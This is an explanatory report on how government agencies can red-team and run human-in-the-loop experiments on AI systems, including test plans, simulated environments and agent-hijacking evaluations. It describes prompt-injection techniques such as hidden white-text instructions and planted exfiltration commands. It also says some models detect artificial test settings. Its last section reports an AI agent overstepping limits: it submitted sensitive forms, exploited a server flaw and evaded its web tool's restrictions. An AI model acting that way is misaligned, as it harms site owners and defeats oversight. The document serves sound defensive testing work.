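# Red-teaming and human-in-the-loop experiments for assessing the risks of government AI systems

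## Government AI systems and the two ways of testing them

Government bodies use artificial intelligence (AI) to answer questions from the public, advise officials, match faces and plan military operations. Some are starting to let it carry out tasks. Two methods help an agency find out what could go wrong before it relies on such a system. In red-teaming, people or programs try to make the system fail or cause harm. In a human-in-the-loop experiment, people use the system as they would at work, under controlled conditions, and researchers measure what the people and the system achieve together.

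### Five kinds of government system

Most people will first encounter government AI through a public chatbot. GOV.UK Chat, which the British government launched in its mobile app on 14 May 2026, answers questions in everyday language using about 80,000 pages of official guidance. In the seven weeks before the launch, when it was open to app users without publicity, more than 7,800 people asked it over 15,000 questions, according to the Government Digital Service's *Answers in seconds, 24/7* (2026).

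Other systems advise the officials who decide cases. The Home Office, Britain's interior ministry, has two such tools for asylum claims. Asylum Case Summarisation condenses the transcript of a claimant's interview, and Asylum Policy Search answers caseworkers' questions about official policy on the claimant's country. All asylum decision-makers have had the search tool since July 2025 and the summaries since April 2026, according to *The Use of ChatGPT in Asylum Decisions* by Open Rights Group, a digital rights organisation. The group campaigns for a ban on AI in immigration decisions, but it drew its facts largely from ministers' answers and freedom-of-information requests.

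The Metropolitan Police in London uses software to compare the faces of people passing its cameras with a watchlist, and officers decide whether to stop anyone the software flags. In 2025, the US Defense Department commissioned Thunderforge, a project that uses language models to help staff draft and compare plans for military operations.

Software agents, the newest kind of government AI system, take steps of their own, such as filling in and submitting a form, while chatbots only reply. The British chatbot team was still experimenting with agents in March 2026. In the United States, the chatbot America.gov opened on 29 September 2026, and the president ordered agencies to integrate many of their services with it, as Robles (2026) reported in *White House launches AI-powered ‘America.gov’ digital front door*. For now it only gives information. It should support forms, applications and renewals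 from 2027, according to Oberoi (2026) in *The US government now has an AI chatbot*. If agents take over that work, they could file incorrect forms as well as give people wrong information.

### What sets government use apart

Someone who dislikes a shop's chatbot can shop elsewhere, but people often cannot avoid a government system. Users of the GOV.UK app can choose whether to switch its chatbot on, as Trendall (2026) noted in *AI chatbot fully integrated into GOV.UK app*. Asylum claimants cannot choose whether AI summarises their case, and Open Rights Group found that the Home Office does not tell them when it has.

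Government decisions also carry legal force. A refusal of asylum stands unless the claimant gets it overturned. Even a chatbot that makes no decisions can leave people in legal trouble. LITRG, a British group that works on tax for people on low incomes, reminds readers in *The new GOV.UK chatbot* (2026) that taxpayers remain responsible for complying with the rules, whatever the chatbot tells them.

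The attackers also differ, since a company's chatbot mostly has to withstand pranksters and fraudsters, while a government's is a likely target for hostile states. MITRE's *AI Red Teaming* (2024), a memo from a non-profit that runs research centres for the US government, counts the people who work with the AI as part of the "attack surface", meaning everything an attacker could aim at. A hostile state that wants to sway a decision may find a hurried official easier to fool than the software.

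Finally, an agency usually buys its model rather than building it. GOV.UK Chat uses Anthropic's Claude models, which the Government Digital Service accesses through Amazon. Open Rights Group says both asylum tools use OpenAI's GPT-4o. Google is the technology partner for America.gov. A buyer has few ways to find out how the supplier trained the model, and may later replace it with a newer one that behaves differently. MITRE therefore urged the US government to require independent red-teaming of high-risk systems before purchase and throughout their use.

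A system can change quickly even without a new purchase. On its first day, America.gov answered a question about fraud in the 2020 presidential election by citing federal assessments that had found no fraud large enough to change the outcome. A day later, it answered the same question by saying that it does not comment on past elections. The Straits Times' *US government’s new AI chatbot pulls back from debunking Trump* (2026) could not establish whether the administration had altered the settings. Whatever the cause, the results of a test on the first day would have been out of date by the second.

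### Risk, model and system

The *AI Risk Management Framework* (2023) of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) defines risk as a measure that combines the probability of an event with the size of its consequences. The simplest way to combine them is to multiply. At a workshop recorded in the National Academies' *Human and Organizational Factors in AI Risk Management* (2025), Hanna Wallach of Microsoft Research described estimating how likely each event is and how undesirable the people concerned would find it, then ranking the events by the product.

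An accuracy score shows how often a chatbot's answers fall short, but not how much harm they could do. The Government Digital Service's *5 things we learned testing GOV.UK Chat* (2026) put the chatbot's accuracy at 90% across all topics. At that rate, 15,000 questions would yield up to 1,500 answers that fall short. Many of those would do little harm, since the assessors fail any answer that misses part of what the published guidance requires. But when LITRG asked in May 2026 whether capital gains tax would be due on a house given to a sister, the chatbot answered that it would not. Tax law generally treats such a gift as a sale at market value, and the bill can be large. The score counts this error and a missing detail about opening hours as one failure each.

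Multiplying the probability of a loss by its size can hide important differences between risks. A one-in-ten chance of losing £10 and a one-in-100,000 chance of losing £100,000 both give an expected loss of £1, yet few agencies would treat them alike. It is therefore worth keeping the probability and the size of the loss alongside their product.

The probability can refer to the model or to the system. The *model* is the trained AI, such as Claude. The *system* is the model together with its data, tools, interface, users and procedures. In LITRG's test, for example, the testers asked whether someone with a pension of £33,000 has to repay the winter fuel payment, a state contribution to heating bills. The answer opened with a confident no and included, further down, a suggestion to check whether one's income exceeds the threshold, which is £35,000 and applies to all taxable income, not only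 the pension. A marker who reads the whole answer might let it pass, but a pensioner whose other income takes them over the threshold will get it wrong if they stop after the first line. A test of the model alone does not show how pensioners read the answer.

Most tests nevertheless assess models in isolation, according to a review of current practice that Laura Weidinger of Google DeepMind described to the National Academies workshop. This is understandable, because testers have little time and can get access to a model more easily than to a working office.

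### Red-teaming

The "red" in red-teaming comes from war games. Prussian officers of the early 19th century trained with *Kriegsspiel*, in which blue pieces stood for their own troops and red ones for the enemy, as Majumdar, Pendleton and Gupta (2025) recount in *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming*. During the Cold War, the RAND Corporation ran simulations for the US government in which a red team played the Soviet Union. The National Security Agency brought the idea to computing in the 1980s, when independent evaluators began to simulate attacks on classified systems. After the attacks of 11 September 2001, the Pentagon also used red teams to challenge its own planners' assumptions.

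Generative AI, the kind that produces text or images, made the term "red-teaming" widely known. Less than a year after the release of ChatGPT in November 2022, the hacker conference DEF CON hosted the largest AI red-teaming exercise up to that time. In a typical exercise, testers learn what the model must not do, then try different prompts until one makes the model do it.

Majumdar and colleagues object that this limits red-teaming to attacking an existing product, when it is too late to ask whether the task needed AI at all. Specialists also disagree about what the term covers. Participants at a December 2024 workshop held by CSET, a technology policy centre at Georgetown University, generally thought that red-teaming involves adversarial methods (CSET, 2025), while some researchers hold that it need not imitate an adversary. A workable definition that allows for both views is structured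 testing in which people or programs deliberately try to make a system fail or cause harm. The tester may play a foreign spy or a confused pensioner, as long as the aim is to bring about a failure.

GOV.UK Chat went through several rounds of red-teaming. Colleagues from across government "tried their hardest to break" an early version (Government Digital Service, 2024). The team later red-teamed the chatbot with Anthropic and the AI Security Institute, the British government's AI testing body, according to a minister's parliamentary answer republished on the website Parallel Parliament (*Artificial Intelligence*, 2026). A supplier knows its model better than anyone, but it also has an interest in the result, which is one reason MITRE insists on independent testers.

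Members of the public also tried, without being asked, to "jailbreak" the chatbot, that is, to trick it into an inappropriate or harmful response. The Government Digital Service counted 508 such attempts during two pilots, and the chatbot's guardrails stopped all of them. A guardrail is a rule about what the system must give or withhold, together with the mechanism that enforces it. The result is encouraging, but nobody knows how skilled these users were, and the count would not include any trick that the team failed to notice. According to CSET, red-teaming can prove that a weakness exists but cannot guarantee that there is none.

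### Human-in-the-loop experiments and human oversight

A red team looks for the worst that can happen, while a human-in-the-loop experiment is a controlled test of ordinary use. People use the AI system as they would on the job, and researchers measure how well the people and the system perform together, such as the share of cases they decide correctly. A comparison group usually does the same work without the AI.

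The Home Office piloted its summary tool this way. Caseworkers with the tool got through interview transcripts 23 minutes (32%) faster on average than a comparison group, according to a minister's answer in Parallel Parliament's *Asylum* (2026), which implies that the work takes about 72 minutes without AI. The department was most interested in time, since its *Evaluation of AI trials in the asylum decision making process* (2025) presents both tools as ways to speed up the work.

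In the Home Office pilot, specialists read every summary before the caseworkers saw it and removed the 9% they judged inaccurate or incomplete, according to a further ministerial answer in Parallel Parliament's *Asylum*. This protected the claimants, but it also meant that the caseworkers never saw a summary that the specialists had recognised as bad, so the pilot could not show whether they would have caught one. In live use, caseworkers receive summaries without this screening. *The Home Office Is Using AI to Summarise Asylum Interviews* (Illingworth, 2026) reports that Open Rights Group found the department's experts had checked 0.3% of the summaries generated between April and July 2026, and that 45 of 203 summaries checked by the Home Office (22%) failed. This rate is not strictly comparable with the pilot's 9%, because the checkers may have applied a different standard.

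Bot Mutiny's *Home Office's OpenAI-Based Asylum Tools May Face UK Watchdog Probe, WIRED Reports* (2026) relates the Home Office's answer to such criticism, which is that trained caseworkers make the decisions and the tools only assist. This is a claim about *human oversight*, the safeguard of having a person review or overrule an AI output in live use. People easily confuse oversight with the human-in-the-loop experiment because both put a person next to the machine, but the experiment tests whether the oversight works. The safeguard can be weak. In GOV.UK Chat's test phase, the reviewer was the user, who had asked because they did not know the answer. Under "human review" in the official record, DSIT, the British technology department, wrote that users see which pages an answer came from and are encouraged to check them.

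### What a benchmark leaves out

A benchmark is a fixed set of questions with a fixed way of marking the answers. The Government Digital Service (2026) describes how the GOV.UK Chat team runs such tests against reference answers whenever it changes the system, using a second language model as one of the markers. These tests are cheap and fast, and because the questions stay the same, the team can see whether a new version is better than the last. Red-teaming and experiments with caseworkers can't provide that comparison every week.

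An average over many questions can hide a few very bad answers. When the Open Data Institute, a British research body, tested models on citizens' questions about government, it found that they were generally accurate but that some answers were significantly wrong. Accuracy dropped when researchers forced the models to be brief. Benchmarks of this kind also don't include the person who acts on the answer.

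Suppose a benefits agency buys a model with a benchmark score of 96% and uses it to draft decision letters. One draft refuses a payment because it leaves out an exception for carers. The official has a long queue and the draft reads well, so she signs it. The claimant loses the money because the system as a whole failed, even though the model's score was sound.

Let *e* be the share of drafts that are wrong and *a* the share of wrong drafts that officials accept. If officials never add errors to correct drafts, the share of cases that end in a wrong letter is *e* × *a*. With *e* at 4%, a thousand cases produce 40 wrong drafts. Officials who accept one in ten of these send out 4 wrong letters, while officials who accept nine in ten send out 36. The benchmark estimates *e* if its questions resemble the real cases, but it doesn't measure *a*.

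A more accurate model does not necessarily reduce the number of wrong letters. Suppose an upgrade cuts *e* from 4% to 2%, but the officials check less carefully because they now see fewer mistakes. This is an instance of automation bias, the tendency to follow automated advice even when other evidence shows it is wrong. If *a* rises from 30% to 70%, the number of wrong letters per thousand goes up from 12 to 14.

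A human-in-the-loop experiment would show whether officials sign AI-drafted decision letters that are wrong. Researchers give one group of officials cases with AI drafts, some of them wrong, and have a second group write the letters unaided. The researchers already know the correct outcomes, so they can compare the share of wrong letters in each group. A red team would more likely find another way to cause the same harm. It might hide an instruction in a document that a claimant uploads, so that the model drafts whatever decision the attacker wants. This would show that someone can produce a wrong draft on purpose, but not how often a tired official signs an accidental one.

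## Deciding what to test and what counts as failure

Before a red team can try to break a system, someone has to decide what would count as breaking it. Researchers who run an experiment with caseworkers likewise need to know which decisions are wrong. An agency can settle both in a test plan, in six steps:

1. Describe the use and the users.
2. List the possible harms and the people who would bear them.
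3. Write a threat model, which states who might cause each harm, with what access, skill and aim.
4. State what the system must give and what it must withhold.
5. Set pass marks, meaning the results the system has to reach, before anyone tests it.
6. Assign each question to red-teaming, a human-in-the-loop experiment, a benchmark or none of them.

NIST's draft *The TEVV-Athlon Framework for Evaluating AI Systems* (2026) takes a similar approach, setting out a four-stage method for building an assessment around an organisation's own objectives.

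### The use and its users

A hypothetical benefits agency wants an AI assistant for its caseworkers. The assistant reads claim files, answers caseworkers' questions and drafts decisions in 200,000 cases a year. A caseworker signs or changes every draft. Some drafts stop a payment, and the agency will tolerate at most 20 wrongful stoppages a year, which is 1 in 10,000 cases.

The description should cover working conditions as well as functions. Caseworkers have long queues, and many files run to hundreds of pages. Claimants and other people can upload documents, so text written by strangers reaches the model. Claimants never use the assistant, but the results affect them.

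Once it has this description, the agency can decide whether to test the model alone or the whole system. In *Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products*, Bullwinkel, Minnich and colleagues (2025) draw on the work of Microsoft's red team, which has tested more than 100 products, to argue for attacking the whole system. An attack that works on the model alone may fail against the finished product, and testers who look only at the model miss weaknesses in the software around it. In one video-processing application, the team found an outdated component that let an attacker use a specially made video file to reach internal resources, a flaw that tests of the model would not have revealed.

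Connecting a model to a document search, or slightly changing its standing instructions, can also make it less safe, according to research cited by Goh, Khoo and colleagues (2025) in *Measuring What Matters*. They work for GovTech Singapore, the government's technology agency, which sends test prompts to the complete application and judges only the responses. An agency that is choosing between suppliers and has no system yet may still want to test models on their own. For the benefits assistant, however, testing the complete application is not enough, because its output is a draft that a caseworker still has to sign.

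### Harms and who bears them

An agency can borrow a general list of harms, such as NIST's list of generative AI risks, or write its own. General lists help people notice harms they might otherwise forget. But Derczynski and colleagues (2023), in *Assessing Language Model Deployment with Risk Cards*, consider them too broad for judging a particular use. False information, for example, may be a high risk when someone asks a model about politics and a low one when they ask it for a story. *A Risk Taxonomy and Reflection Tool for Large Language Model Adoption* (2024), written for public health, offers questions for weighing risks against benefits, with the caution that the right questions depend on the use and the population served.

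GovTech Singapore wrote its own list, with three main categories. "Undesirable content" includes hate speech. "Specialised advice" covers unqualified legal, medical or financial guidance, which people may trust more when it comes from a government chatbot. "Political content" could make the public service look partisan. Goh and colleagues advise splitting a category only if its parts need different remedies, and dropping tests that do not fit the system's purpose. For instance, a chatbot that teaches biology has to discuss medical matters, so GovTech would not test it for medical advice.

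This list suits chatbots that talk to the public. If the benefits agency copied it, it would miss its most serious harm, because a letter that wrongly stops a payment can be polite, apolitical and free of advice. It makes sense to start from a general list, remove what does not apply and add harms specific to the system's work.

Writing down who bears each harm guards against the agency noticing mainly the harms that appear in its own accounts. Those accounts show undue payments, but may contain no trace of a claimant who gives up after their payments are wrongly stopped.

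### Who helps to define harm

GovTech's own legal, product, technical and compliance staff review the list. *Red-Teaming in the Public Interest*, by Singh, Blili-Hamelin and colleagues, argues that the public should help decide what counts as harm. Data & Society, a research institute, and the AI Risk and Vulnerability Alliance, a non-profit, ran the study jointly. The researchers interviewed 26 practitioners and participants and observed three public events: the DEF CON exercise in August 2023, a test of chatbots' answers about elections in January 2024, and a community event in Tulsa, Oklahoma, in February 2024.

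Singh and colleagues argue that calling an output a failure takes a value judgement. One interviewee defined a failure as anything a human would say "this shouldn't have happened" about. People mostly agree that a model should not leak private information, but they disagree about whether it treats different views fairly. If the developer alone writes the rules, it settles such disagreements according to its own values. Outsiders also know things that developers do not. At DEF CON, a student from a small town in India asked a model about her town and got a generic answer. Public events usually invite people to test a finished product, but Singh and colleagues want them to have a say while a system is still in development.

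Interviewees also raised the main objections. An expert on AI governance complained that companies recruit testers without relevant training, and asked why anyone should believe their results. A participant in Tulsa thought most people in the room were beginners and that the event could overwhelm them. Another expert, who works in government, said that members of the public do not care about design details and "just want to be protected".

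Cost is the other objection. Large groups of experts are expensive to gather and train, and one company's safety specialist said her team red-teams only major releases because of the time and money involved. Crowdworkers, who do small paid tasks online, are cheaper but have a reason to hurry. Researchers at the AI company Anthropic found that some of them reused one attack template and only swapped words in it.

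The researchers found interviewees through their own networks and referrals, so the study can show which arguments people in the field make, but not how common those arguments are. The non-profit partner had also helped host the DEF CON event. No one compared a harm list written with the public's help to one written without it, so the size of the benefit is unknown.

Still, the objections apply more to finding failures than to defining them. A claimant can explain that she would lose her flat after three weeks without money, even if she doesn't know how to attack a language model. The benefits agency could hold a few meetings with claimants, welfare advisers and caseworkers before it finalises its list, and leave the attacks to specialists. These meetings would also cost far less than a public red-teaming event.

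### The threat model

Microsoft's team starts with the harm and works backwards to the ways it could happen. Bullwinkel and colleagues describe each possible failure in five parts: the system, the actor, the techniques, the weakness that makes the failure possible, and the impact.

For the benefits agency, the impact might be that a claimant loses her income. The actor is her estranged husband, who wants to hurt her. He cannot log in to the system, but he can use the agency's website to report a change in her circumstances and attach a document. His technique is to add a line to the document telling the assistant to recommend stopping the payment, in white text on a white background so that the caseworker sees only an ordinary letter. The weakness is that language models do not reliably distinguish the operator's instructions from text in the documents they process.

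The actor may also mean no harm. Microsoft's team plays ordinary users as well as attackers, and considers harmful content probably worse when someone triggers it by accident than when someone deliberately elicits it. At the benefits agency, the person most likely to cause a wrongful stoppage is a tired caseworker who signs a bad draft.

A threat model also helps the agency decide what not to test. For example, some attackers disguise their instructions in a code such as base64, which turns text into strings of letters and digits. Larger models can often read these strings, but Bullwinkel and colleagues consider it a waste of resources to test this attack on a small model that can't.

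### What the system must give and withhold

Testers can mark an answer only if they know what it should contain. When the benefits assistant drafts a decision to stop a claimant's benefits, it must give the rule that applies, the page of the file with the evidence, and any exception that might protect the claimant. It must not make a recommendation if evidence is missing, and it must never show a caseworker the file of a claimant who isn't on their list.

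An AI system can fail by giving answers that break a rule or by refusing harmless requests. Some developers measure both, as a "violation rate" and a "false refusal rate". Goh and colleagues use refusals as a practical sign of safety, which makes sense for a public chatbot that someone is trying to provoke but could mislead in a benefits office. Claim files contain accounts of violence and self-harm, and an assistant that declined to summarise them would look safe even if the caseworker missed facts that entitle a claimant to an exemption. Goh and colleagues also caution that safety scores do not measure usefulness.

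### Pass marks

The benefits agency has a limit of 1 in 10,000, but it must first define what it is counting. It might define a wrongful stoppage as a signed decision that ends a payment the claimant was entitled to, given the rules and the evidence on file that day. This definition excludes cases where the claimant sends the decisive document a month later.

The limit applies to the assistant and the caseworkers together. As with the wrong decision letters, the calculation multiplies the share of cases with a wrong draft by the share of those drafts that staff sign. If caseworkers add no wrongful stoppages of their own, the result must be no more than 1 in 10,000.

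If caseworkers sign one in ten of the wrong drafts, the assistant can produce them in 1 in 1,000 cases, or 200 a year. If they sign half, it can produce them in only 1 in 5,000 cases, or 40 a year. The agency therefore can't set a pass mark for the software without assuming what share of wrong drafts its staff will sign. If it assumes one in ten, that figure becomes a pass mark too, and the agency has to test whether staff meet it.

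A maximum failure rate is often the wrong pass mark for attacks, because someone who finds a document that fools the assistant can send it again or publish the trick. The agency may therefore decide that a single successful attack counts as failure. It should also record in the plan who will fix failures and which budget will fund the work. *AI Red-Teaming Is Not a One-Stop Solution to AI Harms* (Friedler, Singh and colleagues, 2023) recommends that organisations commit these resources before the exercise begins.

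### Choosing a method for each question

Red-teaming can show whether someone can make a failure happen, a benchmark how often the software fails, and an experiment what staff do with its output. NIST has drafted guidance on benchmarks in *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*. The benefits agency's plan might look like this:

| Harm and who bears it | Threat model | Pass mark | Method |
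|---|---|---|---|
| Claimant faces a loss of income because the draft overlooks evidence | No attacker; the file is long or contradictory | Draft wrongly stops a payment in at most 1 in 1,000 cases | Benchmark |
| Claimant loses income because a caseworker signs a wrong draft | No attacker; the caseworker has a long queue | Caseworkers sign at most 1 in 10 drafts that wrongly stop a payment | Human-in-the-loop experiment |
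| Claimant loses income because someone manipulates the draft | Estranged partner with little skill, who can send documents but cannot log in | No hidden instruction changes a recommendation | Red-teaming |
| Taxpayers fund false claims | Skilled fraudsters who can upload many documents | No hidden instruction changes a recommendation | Red-teaming |
| Claimant's new address reaches a violent former partner | Bribed caseworker with a valid login | Assistant discloses nothing from files outside the caseworker's list | Red-teaming |
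| Abuse victim misses an exemption because the assistant will not summarise her account | No attacker | Assistant declines at most 1 in 1,000 readable files | Benchmark |
| Claimants who write poor English get worse decisions | No attacker | Recommendations differ in at most 1 in 1,000 pairs of files with the same facts | Benchmark |

The marks in the first two rows multiply to 1 in 10,000, which uses up the whole tolerance. That leaves no room for stoppages that an attacker causes, so the mark for hidden instructions has to be zero. The agency will also need a large test, because a small one cannot confirm a rate as low as 1 in 10,000.

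None of these methods can answer some questions. Ministers and the public have to decide whether software should have any part in stopping people's income. The agency will have to watch what happens after launch to learn whether caseworkers forget the rules after five years with an assistant.

The agency should also give the red team some time to test without a list of known harms. An interviewee told Singh and colleagues that testers who receive such a list tend to rely on it, even when the organisers encourage them to look further. Open-ended instructions are better for discovering new harms, though a list makes testers less likely to skip known ones.

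### How plans go wrong

One common mistake is to describe a harm too vaguely. At DEF CON, organisers set 21 specific challenges, one of which was to make a model reveal a hidden credit card number. That challenge drew more than 2,000 attempts, including repeats, and over 1,000 succeeded, according to Friedler and colleagues. Nobody needed to debate whether a number had leaked, whereas testers and judges could have argued about every entry if the task had been to show that a model was "unfair".

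The benefits agency avoids this by comparing pairs of files that contain the same facts, one in fluent English and one in poor English. The comparison gives a clear result, but it defines fairness narrowly. It would not detect a claim form so difficult that some people never finish it.

Another mistake is to set the pass mark after seeing the results. Goh and colleagues suggest using the first results as a baseline, because there is no general standard for "safe enough" and organisations differ in the risks they can accept. This is a reasonable way to track whether a chatbot is improving, but a poor way to set a limit on serious harm. Suppose the benefits agency's first test points to wrongful stoppages in 1 in 2,000 cases, or 100 a year, and the developers then halve the rate. That would count as a success against the baseline, but 50 people a year would still wrongly lose their income,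 two and a half times as many as the agency had said it would tolerate.

An agency can have good reasons to change a pass mark. Goh and colleagues note that a system with a poor score may still be safe enough to use if other safeguards, such as requiring users to log in, make attacks less likely. The agency should then name the safeguard, test it and record why it changed the mark, because otherwise almost any result can pass.

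Agencies can also forget to test the staff who will use the system. A writer in Corporate Compliance Insights, a trade publication, warns that organisations can become very good at showing that they completed an assessment, but not that they assessed the right risk. The benefits agency could run thousands of files through its assistant, find that 1 in 1,000 drafts wrongly stops a payment, and report that the software has passed. If caseworkers sign half of those faulty drafts instead of the one in ten the agency assumed, 100 claimants a year will wrongly lose their payments, five times the limit.

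## Building a simulated environment for the test

To learn how many faulty drafts its caseworkers sign, the benefits agency has to give them faulty drafts, and it can't do that while real claimants' income depends on the result. A red team that wants to plant hostile instructions in a claim file has the same problem. Both need a simulated environment, a replica of the setting where the system is used, with invented records, tools or users, so that failures harm nobody.

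Every replica leaves something out. Adding realism takes money and staff time, and it can also be dangerous in tests of software agents, because an agent that can reach real websites can damage them. But results from a crude replica may not hold in a real office, and some models can now detect an artificial setting and may behave differently there.

### Records, tools and databases

Synthetic case records are files about people who do not exist. Staff can write them by hand, generate them with a language model, or alter real files until nobody can recognise the person. Whoever invents a file decides its facts, so they know the correct decision before the test starts. With real files, experts may first have to debate what the decision should have been.

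If an experienced caseworker needs two hours to write each case file, 300 files take 600 hours, or about 16 working weeks. A language model can produce them in an afternoon, but someone still has to check that each file supports only one decision. Altered real files look the most convincing, but a rare illness or an unusual job can identify a claimant even without a name.

Synthetic files are misleading mainly because they are too tidy. Real files contain blurred photographs of letters, duplicate forms, and sometimes a document about somebody else. An assistant that does well on tidy files may miss the decisive page in a messy one. The agency can reproduce these flaws without copying anyone's personal information by counting how many pages in a sample of real files are unreadable, duplicated or misfiled, and building the same proportions into the synthetic files.

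The system also needs something to search and write to. The simplest replacement for a database is a small program that returns a fixed reply to each request. A full working copy is more realistic, but someone has to install it, fill it with invented records and update it whenever the original changes. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes a method that takes less work, in which a second language model generated every tool's response. Testers can then simulate an attack on a company's servers without setting up any servers, although the second model may return a file that the agent deleted ten steps earlier.

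The simulated environment should copy the real system's access rights exactly. If the assistant can open every record in the replica but only one caseworker's list in the real database, the red team will report leaks that could never happen. The team will also miss possible leaks by email if the replica blocks outgoing messages that the real system would send.

### Test sites and exercises

Written records can't be used to test live face matching, which depends on light, camera angles and the way people move. The US Department of Homeland Security has a site in Maryland where volunteers walk past cameras as they would at an airport. Such a site needs a building, equipment and hundreds of paid volunteers of different ages and skin colours. The volunteers also cooperate, unlike people in a London street, who may look at their phones, wear hoods or turn away.

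A test can also mislead if too many of the people scanned are on the watchlist. Suppose the software wrongly flags one passer-by in 1,000. If it scans 10,000 people and one of them is wanted, police get about ten false alerts and at most one correct one. At a test site where half of the volunteers are on the watchlist, nearly every alert is correct, so officers who take part learn to trust the software too much.

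A military exercise replaces the war with a map, invented intelligence reports and a control team that plays the enemy and decides how each move turns out. The main burden is the time it takes from officers whom their units can barely spare. Planners know that nobody will die and that the exercise will end on a set date, so they may take risks they would refuse in a real crisis. The outcome also depends on the control team's guesses about the enemy, which may be wrong in the same way as the planners' own.

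### Whether AI can play the people

Because people are the expensive part of a test, testers may want to simulate them too. For a public chatbot, they can write a script of questions, which makes versions of the system easy to compare but does not react to a bad answer. They can also instruct a language model to play a user, such as a widower asking about help with heating bills, and let it converse with the chatbot. A thousand such conversations cost little, but the model tends to write in full sentences and process the whole answer, even though a real widower may stop reading after the first line.

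In *Human vs. Machine*, Lamparth, Corso and colleagues (2024) tested language models as substitutes for expert players in a wargame about a fictional crisis between the United States and China. They had 214 national security experts play in teams and compared the teams' choices with the models' choices. In some runs a model chose directly for a whole team, while in others it first wrote out a discussion between the imagined players.

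The models and the experts chose broadly similar courses of action, but their individual actions differed significantly, and the models could be more aggressive. The results also depended on the model and on whether it wrote a discussion first. Those discussions were poor and unnaturally harmonious. When the researchers described the players as pacifists or as aggressive sociopaths, the models' choices did not differ significantly.

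This last result is the strongest argument against replacing human participants with AI, because organizers bring several people together so that they will differ and argue. Newer models may imitate individuals better, but until someone shows that they do so for the officials in question, AI players are best used in rehearsals, where organizers can find unclear instructions or scenarios with no way out before the human participants arrive.

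### A test bed for a software agent

Suppose a town council wants an agent to renew residents' parking permits. The agent reads emails and attached documents, looks up the resident in a register, takes the fee and issues the permit. Its test bed needs invented records and copied tools like any other, but because the agent takes actions, the council must also make sure that those actions have no effect outside the test.

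The test bed therefore runs on an isolated network. After a series of accidents in 2026, Anthropic asked outside organisations that test its unreleased models with reduced safeguards to allow only the connection to the model by default, and to verify this restriction before every evaluation. If a test needs some outside access, *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (2026), a joint guide by the US standards body NIST and the security agencies NSA and CISA, recommends a short list of permitted addresses and a monitored gateway.

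Inside the simulated environment, the council creates fake accounts for residents, staff and a bank. The agent gets a login with the same rights it would have in real use. Each resident's record can contain a detail that exists nowhere else, such as an invented surname, so that testers can trace it if it appears in an outgoing message.

Next, the red team plants hostile text wherever an outsider could put it. A scanned electricity bill might contain an instruction to email the residents' register to an outside address, which in the test bed is another fake mailbox. If the register arrives there, the attack has worked, and a program can check this without anyone interpreting what the agent wrote. The council should also run the same bills without the hostile text to check that the agent still renews permits.

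The test bed logs every message, tool call, database change and network connection, so that someone else can reproduce a failure. After each run, the testers delete the whole environment and start from a clean copy. Otherwise the second run would begin with the first run's permits already issued, and perhaps with notes the first agent left behind.

Finally, testers need a way to stop the test. Anthropic recommends giving a monitor the written limits of the exercise and having it watch the agent's reasoning, actions and network traffic during the run. If the agent breaches a limit, the monitor should end the run and alert a person. Anthropic also advises testers to have the model look for holes in the test bed beforehand, offline and under close supervision. They should also confirm that the task is solvable, because agents that face an impossible task often look for other routes. The limits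 should be written as instructions, such as "do not access the internet", rather than as claims, such as "there is no internet access", which may turn out to be false.

### The agent-hijacking tests

The best-known government tests of this kind used simulated workplaces. In January 2025 the US AI Safety Institute, the NIST testing centre that later became CAISI, published experiments on what it calls agent hijacking, in which hidden instructions make an agent carry out an attacker's task. CAISI's *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations* describes the experiments.

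The institute used AgentDojo, a free test bed from researchers at ETH Zurich with four environments that have simulated tools: an office workspace, a travel service, the messaging program Slack and a bank. In every scenario, a user gives the agent a legitimate task, and the agent comes across hostile text while working on it. The attack succeeds if the agent completes the attacker's task. Inspect Evals' *AgentDojo*, the documentation for a British version, explains that the test bed also records whether the agent completes the user's task.

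The agent ran on an October 2024 version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, one of the models most resistant to attack at the time. The strongest attack that came with AgentDojo succeeded in 11% of cases. Red-teamers from the institute and its British counterpart, the AI Security Institute (AISI), wrote new attacks aimed at this model. They developed the attacks on some of the office tasks and tested them on others, to guard against attacks that work only on the tasks used to develop them. The strongest new attack succeeded in 81% of cases, and the new attacks also worked in the other three environments.

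An agency that had used only the published attacks would have seen the 11% figure and might have bought the product. That low figure mostly showed that the model could resist attacks known when it was released. For a government system that hostile states may target, a test without newly written attacks provides little evidence about safety.

Across five tasks, ranging from sending a harmless email to stealing files and demanding a ransom, hijacking succeeded 57% of the time on average when testers tried each attack once. The average rose to 80% when they tried each attack 25 times, because a model can respond differently to the same input. The higher rate applies to an attacker who can resend an email for free. The averages also hide differences between tasks. Testers often succeeded in tricking the agent into running a malicious program, one of the most harmful tasks, but succeeded less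 often in getting it to steal files on a large scale.

The tests covered one model, which is now old, and the simulated offices had no colleagues who might have noticed a strange email. The institute's staff also had to fix bugs in AgentDojo's own scenarios before they could rely on the results. NIST's *AgentDojo-Inspect* describes their improved version, which they released as free software. Another agency can start from it and replace the travel service with its own forms and registers.

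Later tests were much larger. CAISI worked with AISI, several AI companies and the security firm Gray Swan on data from a public competition in which more than 400 people made over 250,000 attempts to hijack agents. According to CAISI's *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition*, at least one attack succeeded against each of the 13 models, an easy threshold to reach when each model faced about 19,000 attempts on average. The differences between models are more useful to a buyer. Far more attacks succeeded against some models than others, and more capable models were not consistently more resistant. In a separate evaluation, CAISI found models from the Chinese company DeepSeek easier to hijack than leading American ones.

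Attacks that beat a resistant model often worked on weaker models too, but seldom the other way round. A red team that practises on a cheap, weak model may therefore learn little about the more resistant model its agency intends to buy.

### When the test reaches the real world

All these tests depend on the test environment staying isolated from real systems. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (9 October 2026) disclosed that Claude had taken unintended actions on real websites, including some run by US federal, state and local government agencies. In some cases Claude submitted a sensitive form that it should not have. In others it exploited a basic software flaw to run commands on a server, got around a token or fee requirement for data access, or used link-shortening services to evade the limits of its own web tool.

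Anthropic rated the real-world impact as minimal and notified every agency involved. It did not name them, partly at their request, so the rating is hard for outsiders to check. The company also cut live web access for its internal evaluations, as Southern (2026) reported in *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests*. In a similar episode, a public body's own agent may file a form with another authority during a test, or its website may receive forms from someone else's test.

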